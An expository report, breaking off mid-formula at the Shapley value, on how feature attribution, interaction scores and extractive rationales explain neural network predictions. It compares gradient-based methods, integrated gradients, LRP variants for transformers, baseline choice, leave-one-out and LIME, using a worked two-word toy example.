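# Feature importance, feature interactions and extractive rationales as explanations of neural network predictions

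## What these explanations are and what they could claim

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes on examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes an output, such as "cat" or "positive review". People who act on these outputs, in medicine, lending or fact-checking, often want to know why the network produced a particular one. Feature importance scores, feature interaction scores and extractive rationales are three kinds of answer. Each identifies the words, pixels or table columns in the input that mattered for the output. "Mattered" can mean several things, and many disputes about these methods arise because people mean different things by it.

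### From an input to a score

A network that rates film reviews first replaces each word with a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that sets negative totals to zero) and passes the result on. In networks for text, some layers also mix information between word positions, so the numbers at the position of "good" can depend on a "not" just before it. The last layer produces the score, a single number that is high for praise and low for complaint. A network that sorts inputs into several classes computes one score for each class.

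A network's internal representations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and the information those numbers carry. Nobody chooses what these numbers stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of research on network internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that engineers design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it.

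Anyone who has a neural network's weights can print every number it computes, but the numbers are difficult to interpret. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) compares deep networks with linear regression, where a few coefficients show which inputs matter, and with decision trees, where a person can follow the rules from top to bottom. A deep network can have billions of parameters, and its intermediate numbers are hard to relate to anything a person can observe in the text or image.

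Explaining a single prediction is a smaller problem than explaining the whole model. Luo and colleagues call an explanation local if it covers one prediction and global if it covers the model's whole logic. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced one of each from the same image classifier. For the global one, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to raise the score for a class as high as they could, which gave a picture of what the network associates with that class in general. For the local one, they ranked the pixels of one photograph by their influence on its class score.

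The explanations in this report are local, so a score for "good" in one review doesn't show how "good" affects the prediction for another. Even this description is not quite settled. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts explanation methods by whether they answer questions about the data, the model or a decision. He places feature attribution under the model, and assigns "why this decision?" to methods that look for a change to the input that would have reversed the outcome.

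### Three forms

Suppose the network gives a low score to the sentence "The acting was not good."

A feature attribution assigns a number to each of the five words. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap, with darker colours for larger numbers. An interaction score assigns a number to a group of words, here most likely the pair "not" and "good", and measures how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. An extractive rationale is a subset of the words, perhaps "not good", offered without numbers as the reason for the prediction.

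On longer inputs the forms can look quite different from one another. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, works through a fact-checking example, in which a model has to decide whether a passage of evidence supports a claim about the Rodney King riots. The highest single-word scores might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". That list leaves out the matching of claim against evidence, which is the whole task. Scores for pairs can show it, by linking "USA" in one text to "California" in the other, though a bare pair of words is an odd sort of reason. Scores for pairs of phrases do better: "the most populous county in the USA" goes with "Los Angeles County". (Sun uses "highlight" for all of these. Here a highlight is always an extracted subset.)

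Unlike a heatmap, an extractive rationale has to be sufficient, meaning that the selected words alone should lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) set this condition in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, and also required rationales to be short and coherent. In one of their beer reviews, the rationale for a five-star rating of the beer's look includes the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Anyone can check sufficiency by running the model on the selected words alone.

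Two words are enough to make trouble for all three forms. The following toy sentiment model has the input "not good", and these are its outputs for every subset of the words:

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" and "good" | −3 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common in English, where "good" is praise on its own but part of a complaint after "not". Such a table is usually impractical to build. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, and most real networks have no setting for "this word is absent", so the analyst has to decide what to put in the missing word's place.

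### Faithful and plausible

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly confusing the two, and used a hypothetical case to show the difference.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations can improve users' performance without being faithful, if they tend to look better when the model is right. In an extreme case, a system shows a heatmap beside each answer, highlighting random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the first kind of heatmap more convincing, so they accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, even though the heatmaps contain no information about which words the model relied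 on. The stakes are higher for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes a persuasive explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for that judge.

A correct explanation can also look wrong. An image classifier reported in 2017 had learned to recognise horse pictures by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. A heatmap with all its weight on the tag would look absurd, but it would correctly show what the classifier relied on. Strange-looking explanations are hard to interpret because, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note (*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017), an observer cannot easily tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

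People cannot judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If an explanation picks out the same words that human annotators marked, that is evidence only of its plausibility. Sun adds that because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers test faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be faithful for every model, task and input, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They asked instead for degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task or for a given neighbourhood of inputs.

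### Three claims

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what someone uses it to claim. Someone who presents a heatmap with "good" in dark red could mean that the output changes if this word changes (the change claim), that this word deserves this share of the output (the credit claim), or that the network internally represents and uses this word in a certain way (the representation claim).

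The change claim is the easiest to check, because it only requires running the model again. In the toy model, removing "good" from "not good" moves the output from −3 to −1. The claim has to specify the change, since changing a pixel slightly and blacking it out can have different effects. It is also about the model, not the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that users rarely state. If a lender's model gives "income" a large score, that does not show what would happen to an applicant who got a raise, because their savings and debts would probably change as well.

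The feature that moves the output most when changed can differ from the one that deserves the largest share of the credit for it. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives a small example. Let the output be sin(x₁) + cos(x₂), and let both inputs be 0, so that the output is 0 + 1 = 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is cos(0) = 1 and the slope with respect to x₂ is −sin(0) = 0, so a slight change in x₁ moves the output and an equally slight change in x₂ hardly does. But the whole output comes from the cosine term, so x₂ gets the credit even though x₁ has the larger slope. The two measures also have different units, since a slope is output per unit of input and a share is an amount of output.

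The credit answer in that example implicitly assumes that the sharing starts from an output of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. If the baseline here were the input with both values at 0, it would be identical to the input being explained, so there would be no difference to share out and both features would get no credit.

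Choosing a baseline does not determine the shares either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. Moving from a baseline of x₁ = x₂ = 0 to an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 raises the output from 0 to 1. Their own method gives the entire rise to x₁, while an older rule from the economics of cost-sharing gives each input half. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that every attribution method builds in such assumptions and that a heatmap therefore means little until its maker states them. Likewise, the toy model's four outputs do not determine how to divide −3 between "not" and "good", so somebody has to choose a rule.

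The representation claim is of another kind, because it concerns the inside of the network. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state R to represent something, z. R must carry information about z. The system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable behaviour related to z that holds up under small disturbances. And R must play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. (Yetman leaves open whether every one of the four is necessary.)

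The first condition is easy to meet. It requires only that I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) be greater than zero, where H(R) and H(R | z) measure how unpredictable R is before and after one learns z. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A person navigating with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets. Similarly, a pattern inside a sentiment network might differ reliably between texts with and without "not" without the network using that difference.

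Input scores alone seem to provide little support for a claim like this. One network could produce the toy model's four outputs with a general mechanism for negation, and another by storing "not good" as a fixed phrase. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical scores to any two networks whose outputs agree on all inputs, however different their internal workings. This requirement is sensible if the scores are meant to assign credit, but a method that meets it cannot distinguish between these two networks.

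Jacovi and Goldberg found that part of the literature relies on what they call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this were true, a model's behaviour would determine what happens inside it, which would be a reason to reject the conclusion above. But they report the assumption without defending it, and if "reasoning process" means the internal computation, the pair of networks above is a counterexample.

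Researchers can also score a network's internal components directly. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes between attributing an output to input features, to training examples, and to components such as single neurons. Only component scores are about parts of the network, and a high score for a neuron doesn't show what the neuron represents.

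The evidence for these explanations has to be judged separately for each claim. If deleting a highlighted word flips a prediction, that supports a claim about how the prediction changes, but only for that word and that kind of deletion. It does not show that the word received the right share of credit, or that the network has an internal feature for the word's meaning. A proof that the shares add up to the output concerns only credit, not the network's internals. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) similarly recommends defining concretely what one wants to find out before choosing a method.

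### From image classifiers to language models

Simonyan and colleagues made local maps by computing how steeply the class score changes with each pixel. This took one backward pass through the network and no labels beyond those used in training. A month earlier, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus had covered up parts of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. Simonyan and colleagues credit Baehrens and colleagues with a technique similar to their own in 2010.

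Researchers working on text introduced the rationale. Earlier researchers had asked people to mark the important words and used the marks as extra training material. Without such marks, Lei and colleagues trained one module to select words and another to predict from the selection alone, so that the rationale became part of the model instead of an explanation added afterwards. LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around one input, appeared the same year. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, and SHAP, which uses game theory, followed in 2017. In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights, the numbers that control how a network mixes information between word positions, count as explanations. Others were by then studying internal features and the connections between them, work now known as mechanistic interpretability. By mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues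 recount, researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters.

The main families of attribution methods carried over to large language models, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists both gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution. But Pramanik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that most existing techniques were designed for encoders, which process a finished text, and fit poorly with models that generate text.

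A classifier has one output to explain, whereas a language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already generated deserve much of the credit for helping to predict "noir" as the next token, but the part of the prompt that accounts for "noir" is "black". The same method gives either result, depending on which tokens the analyst allows to receive a score.

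Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions. When every token was eligible, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question received 25%. These scores were for predicting the next token, so they don't measure the prompt's influence. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from them that the question did not matter much.

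## Scores computed from gradients

The least computationally intensive way to score the features of an input is to measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each one changes. For a network F and a feature xᵢ, this slope is the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, and the slopes for all the features form the gradient. The software runs the network once on the input (a forward pass), then works back from the output, multiplying the slopes of successive steps together using the chain rule (a backward pass). A single backward pass gives the slopes for every feature, whether the input has five words or a million pixels.

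Taking slopes in the toy model requires a formula that also covers values between absent and present. Let x₁ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let x₂ do the same for "good". Then F = −x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₁x₂ reproduces all four outputs. The slopes are ∂F/∂x₁ = −1 − 4x₂ and ∂F/∂x₂ = 2 − 4x₁. For "not good", where both variables are 1, they are −5 and −2, so slightly reducing either variable would raise the output. Deleting "not" entirely raises the output by 5, and deleting "good" raises it by 2. These changes match the slopes in size only because F is linear in each variable separately, which most networks are not.

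A real text network receives each word as a list of hundreds of numbers rather than a single variable like x₁. Each number has its own slope, and the analyst has to combine the slopes into one score for the word. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. One is to measure the overall size of the word's slopes, which gives a score that is never negative. The other, gradient times input, is to multiply each slope by the number it belongs to and add up the products.

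### Gradient times input, and saturation

Gradient times input multiplies each input by its slope, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, to give an amount of output. If F is a weighted sum of its inputs, these amounts add up to exactly F. For other functions, the method in effect treats the slope as constant between the input and zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that it therefore has a baseline of all zeros that the user never chose. In the toy model, the scores are −5 and −2, which sum to −7 rather than the output of −3, because both scores include the joint term −4x₁x₂ in full.

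Both methods also fail when the output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though x is the only feature and raised the output from 0 to 1.

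Deleting features one at a time can miss features that matter. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. If both inputs are 1, removing either leaves the output unchanged, so each appears to contribute nothing. They also show that gradient times input can exaggerate a feature's contribution. A ReLU unit with a bias of −10 outputs zero until its input x exceeds 10. Just above 10, the output is still close to zero, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 for x and from 0 to −10 for the bias.

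The zero slope at x = 2 correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in x, but measuring how much x contributed to the output requires comparing it with a more distant value.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues make that comparison by adding up slopes along a path. They start from a baseline x′ and move every feature towards its actual value at the same relative pace, so that the position at stage α is x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this path at the rate

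dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Adding up the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′). The right side has one term for each feature, and the total of that term along the path is the feature's score:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores therefore sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. For the saturating function with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, equal to the change in output.

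In the toy model, with both words absent at the baseline, x₁ and x₂ both equal α along the path. The slope for "not" is −1 − 4α, which averages −3. The slope for "good" is 2 − 4α, which averages 0. The scores are therefore −3 and 0, which sum to the output of −3. "Good" scores zero because increasing it raises the output early on the path and lowers it by the same amount later. The network still uses "good" despite this score, since deleting the word changes the output by 2.

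Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features, because any path from baseline to input gives scores with the same sum. If the path adds "not" fully before "good", "not" scores −1 and "good" scores −2. If it adds "good" first, "not" scores −5 and "good" scores +2. Averaging over such orders gives Shapley values, which the next section covers. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

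Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the difference in outputs, though a translation system required 100 to 1,000. Users can compare the sum with the difference and add points if the gap is too large.

The scores can help people find faults in a model. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to examine the architecture, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

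### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no path. It starts with the output score and shares it out among the units of the layer below, then shares out each unit's portion in the same way until it reaches the input. The amount that a unit holds is its relevance. In a layer that computes weighted sums, the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the sum:

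Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ.

Here wᵢⱼ is a weight and bⱼ is a constant called a bias. If a unit with relevance 4 received contributions of 6 and 2, it passes down 3 and 1. The software adds a tiny number to zⱼ to avoid dividing by zero. A function with one input and one output, such as ReLU, passes its relevance down unchanged. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases and the tiny number absorb. LRP researchers call this conservation.

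Shrikumar and colleagues report that, for networks built from such layers, the original LRP rules without the numerical safeguards match gradient times input up to a scaling factor. The basic rule therefore saturates as well. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU unit outputs zero and the whole output of 1 comes from a bias, so x receives no relevance. Practitioners have since developed other rules, particularly for image networks, that weight positive and negative contributions differently.

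Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to handle saturation. They run the network on a reference input and the actual input, and record how much each unit's activation changes between the two. The method then distributes the change in output among the inputs, rather than the raw output. For a function with one input, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. In the saturating example, with a reference of x = 0, the quantity 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 while its ReLU falls from 1 to 0, a ratio of ½. Multiplying the change in x by this ratio gives 2 × ½ = 1, the same score as integrated gradients, with only one backward pass.

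When a network computes the minimum of two inputs whose reference values are both zero, the Rescale rule assigns the entire output to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues thought that this hid the relevance of the other input, so they added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

DeepLIFT and LRP scores depend on how the network is wired as well as the function it computes, so they violate Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that networks with identical outputs receive identical scores.

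### New rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain two operations that the older rules did not handle well, attention and normalisation. In attention, the output at position j is a weighted sum, yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, where the attention weight pᵢⱼ sets how much position i contributes. The network also computes these weights from the input, by comparing a list of numbers from one position (the query) with a list from another (the key), then applying softmax, which turns the results into positive shares that add up to 1. Attention therefore multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input. Normalisation typically centres a layer's numbers on zero and divides them by their spread.

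Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how gradient times input changes the total relevance in normalisation and attention layers. In normalisation, nearly all of it is lost. Doubling all the inputs would also double their spread, so the layer's output would hardly change. The gradients therefore almost cancel when they are multiplied by the inputs and added up. The fraction of relevance that remains is 1 − Var/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant in the layer. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance remains. In attention, the total can come out too high or too low, because the attention weights vary along with the words they multiply.

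To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the spread as constants while computing the explanation. Both layers then become weighted sums, and the ordinary LRP rule applies. Programmers need only mark these quantities as fixed and run gradient times input, so the explanation takes no more computation than before. But the rule ignores how the attention weights were computed, so a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word receives no credit.

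*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) restores the relevance that flows through the attention weights. When an attention weight multiplies a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The weight's half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. Softmax gives equal shares even when all its inputs are zero, so AttnLRP treats part of its output as a bias, which absorbs some of the relevance. For normalisation, AttnLRP keeps the rule that treats the spread as constant.

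Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores by replacing tokens from most to least relevant, and again from least to most, and measuring the area between the two output curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with the language model LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, the constant-weight rule 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. Random scores got −0.07.

The half-and-half split is a convention, and the scores it produces can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The paper also compares two small attention networks without softmax that compute the same function but multiply in a different order.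 AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

They also compared both transformer rules with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT, a 2018 language model. On short film reviews, the constant-weight rule had a correlation of 0.52 with those effects and AttnLRP had 0.22. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. These results seem to contradict those of Achtibat and colleagues, but the two teams used different models and measured different things. An explanation can rank tokens well for cumulative deletion but give inaccurate sizes for their separate effects.

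Arras and colleagues found that the better rule depends on the model. They had models choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was 88% of the time for AttnLRP and 69% for the constant-weight rule. On GPT-2 small the order reversed, with AttnLRP at 71% and the constant-weight rule at 74%. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. Their test assumes that a model that picks the right verb form does so by using the subject.

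Later work has mostly added rules for parts of the network that earlier versions skipped. Transformers need extra numbers that encode each word's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that in models that add these numbers to the input, ignoring their share of the relevance breaks conservation. They treat each input as a pair of word and position and pass relevance to both, but their final map keeps only positive amounts, so it need not sum to the output. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version of LRP that follows the graph of elementary operations that software records for computing gradients, so it is not tied to one architecture.

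Image transformers have diversified even faster. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, examined designs that merge neighbouring patches or restrict attention to small windows. On five of them, extending AttnLRP without new rules made relevance vanish deep in the network or grow to several times the correct total. The heatmaps still highlighted the object, so a test that checked only their location would have missed the error. HiLRP sorts the networks' operations into four types (weighted sums, products, normalisations and rearrangements) and uses one rule for each that conserves relevance. A network with a different kind of mixing, such as a state-space model, would need a fifth rule. The disagreement about attention weights continues, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a 2026 method, DAVE, that again holds them constant.

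### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of images often look speckled because the gradients of a deep network can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) proposed adding random noise to the image many times, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. This works with any gradient method. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), noise of about 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave sharper maps. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range, which adds new noise to the average.

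Smoothing can produce a cleaner picture without making it more faithful. In Achtibat and colleagues' deletion test on an image transformer, SmoothGrad scored −0.04, about the same as random importance scores, while gradient times input without smoothing scored 0.80.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) produces a coarser map. A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, slides small pattern detectors across the picture, and its last convolutional layer produces small grids showing where each detector responded. Grad-CAM weights these grids by the gradient of the class score, combines them into one map, and enlarges it to the size of the image. The map is therefore only as detailed as the grids, and it makes sense only if positions in the grids still correspond to positions in the image. Nishankar and colleagues report that on EfficientViT, which lacks a suitable final grid, Grad-CAM's highest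 point fell on the object less often than a randomly placed point would.

These are the main assumptions and costs for explaining one output:

| Method | Main assumption | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A tiny change is the change of interest | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | The slope stays the same down to an input of zero | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline means "absent", and the network behaves sensibly on blends of baseline and input | Usually 20–300 of each |
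| LRP | Each layer's rule divides relevance fairly | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | The same, with a reference that means "absent" | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| AttnLRP | The factors of a product deserve equal shares | 1 forward, 1 backward (2 forward when saving memory) |
| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies are still fair examples of the input | 1 of each per copy |
| Grad-CAM | The last grid keeps the layout of the image | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |

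### Choosing a baseline

The toy scores of −3 and 0 depend on using an empty text as the baseline. If the baseline is the single word "good", only "not" differs between baseline and input, so it receives the whole change of −5. If the baseline is "not", then "good" receives −2 and "not" receives 0. All three sets of scores are correct, but they are for different comparisons.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For photographs they use a black image. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network recognised the object by its blackness. For text they set the numbers that represent each word to zero. They concede that this is not a valid input, but justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words numbers close to zero.

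Some analysts instead use padding tokens, which software adds to make texts equally long. This assumes that the network treats padding as the absence of a word. Models are usually trained with padding masked out, so they may never have learned to process unmasked padding tokens.

The choice of baseline can change the results considerably. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines for integrated gradients on 500 photographs and one image classifier, using a test in which a higher score is better. A zero image scored 0.16, an image of average colour 0.27 and a blurred copy of the photograph 0.30. The blends between the baseline and the photograph may partly explain the difference. Sarpong and Commey explain that blends with a zero baseline can be out-of-distribution inputs, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and that training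 does not control the gradients at those inputs. A blurred copy stays closer to real images.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that some explanations change even when the prediction does not. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network with the same weights, which took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. To cancel this shift, they changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m, where w is the unit's weight vector and m is the shift. The two networks therefore had the same gradients and predictions. Plain gradient maps were identical, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps for the two networks. SmoothGrad maps differed whenever the maps from the underlying method did.

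Integrated gradients with a black baseline was unaffected by this shift because the baseline moved with the image. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a uniform shift. They could also choose a shift that made the explanation of a digit show a hand-drawn cat. Anyone would notice the cat, but they doubted people would notice a similar manipulation in audio or text.

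The result is less damaging for integrated gradients because the two maps used different baselines, since an image of zeros is white after the uniform shift. An analyst who applies the same shift to the baseline, whether uniform or checkered, gets the original scores back, because x − x′ and the slopes along the path are unchanged. The baseline has to be the same picture in both encodings. Gradient times input and basic LRP have a built-in reference of zero, so their scores depend on an encoding that the user may not know about.

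One way to address the baseline problem is to choose a baseline that suits the task. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used the typical frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over shuffled versions of the same sequence. To find out why a network read a digit as 7 and not 1, an analyst could use an image of a 1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also considers an explicit baseline an advantage because it makes the question clear, but warns against average states that never occur in the real system. An average of many weather maps, for example, may not look like the weather on any day.

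Another reply is to average the scores over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which draws the baselines from a reference distribution, usually the data, and so depends less on any one of them. The scores then sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. If the four versions of the toy input are equally common, "not" receives −2 and "good" receives −0.5. Their sum is −2.5, which is the output of −3 minus the average output of −0.5. "Good" no longer scores zero, but the scores now depend on how common each version is in the chosen collection of texts.

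## Scores computed by removing parts of the input

The methods in this section run the model on altered copies of the input and compare the outputs. Unlike gradient methods, they do not need access to a network's internal calculations, so they work on any kind of model, including one that a company offers only through an online interface.

### Leaving out one feature

Leave-one-out removes a single feature, runs the model again and subtracts the new output from the original. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs. In the toy model, deleting "not" raises the output by 5 and deleting "good" raises it by 2, so their scores are −5 and −2.

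Researchers who work on images call this occlusion. A single pixel rarely matters, so they cover a patch, as Zeiler and Fergus did, and move it across the picture. The scores depend on the size of the patch. A small one may leave enough of a dog visible for the classifier to recognise it, and then no part of the dog gets a high score.

A leave-one-out score gives the change in output when one feature is deleted, but the scores are not shares of the output. Like gradient times input in the toy model, they count the joint effect of two features twice. They can also miss features that matter, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' saturated network. Both problems arise because leave-one-out tests each feature only when all the others are present.

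### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes many features at once. To explain a prediction about a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each shortened text, and fits a surrogate to the results. The surrogate is a weighted sum,

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the attributions. LIME chooses them to make the squared errors (f(z) − g(z))² small, and errors on texts close to the original count for more. The importance of each text is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words.

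The toy model has only four possible inputs, so no sampling is necessary. If all four are weighted equally, the best fit has an intercept of 1 and slopes of −3 for "not" and 0 for "good". Each slope is the average effect of adding that word. Adding "not" changes the output by −1 when "good" is absent and by −5 when it is present, while adding "good" changes it by +2 when "not" is absent and by −2 when it is present. For the inputs with neither word, only "not", only "good" and both words, the surrogate predicts 1, −2, 1 and −2. The real outputs are 0, −1, 2 and −3, so the surrogate is wrong by 1 on every input.

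Changing the weights cannot remove this error. In any weighted sum, adding "not" has the same effect whether or not "good" is there, but in the model the two effects differ by −4. That difference belongs to the pair, so a list of separate scores cannot represent it. Interaction scores are designed to record it. With any weights, the sizes of the four errors add up to at least 4.

The choice of neighbourhood determines how the surrogate's error is spread across the inputs. If only the full text and the two single deletions count, the slopes become −5 for "not" and −2 for "good", the same as the leave-one-out scores. The surrogate is then right on those three inputs and wrong by 4 on the empty text. As the neighbourhood widens, the slope for "not" moves towards −3 and the slope for "good" towards 0, and the model provides no basis for deciding which width is correct.

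Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled texts and showing this to the user. The choice of removable parts also limits what LIME can explain. If a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", LIME can't explain this by greying out patches, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

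Random sampling adds uncertainty, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. More samples also take more time. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining an image network took them about ten minutes.

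Even a rough surrogate can expose a serious fault in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier (not a neural network) to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new examples. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" scored highly because it appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

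### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised his rule in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For explanations, the features are the members and the output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

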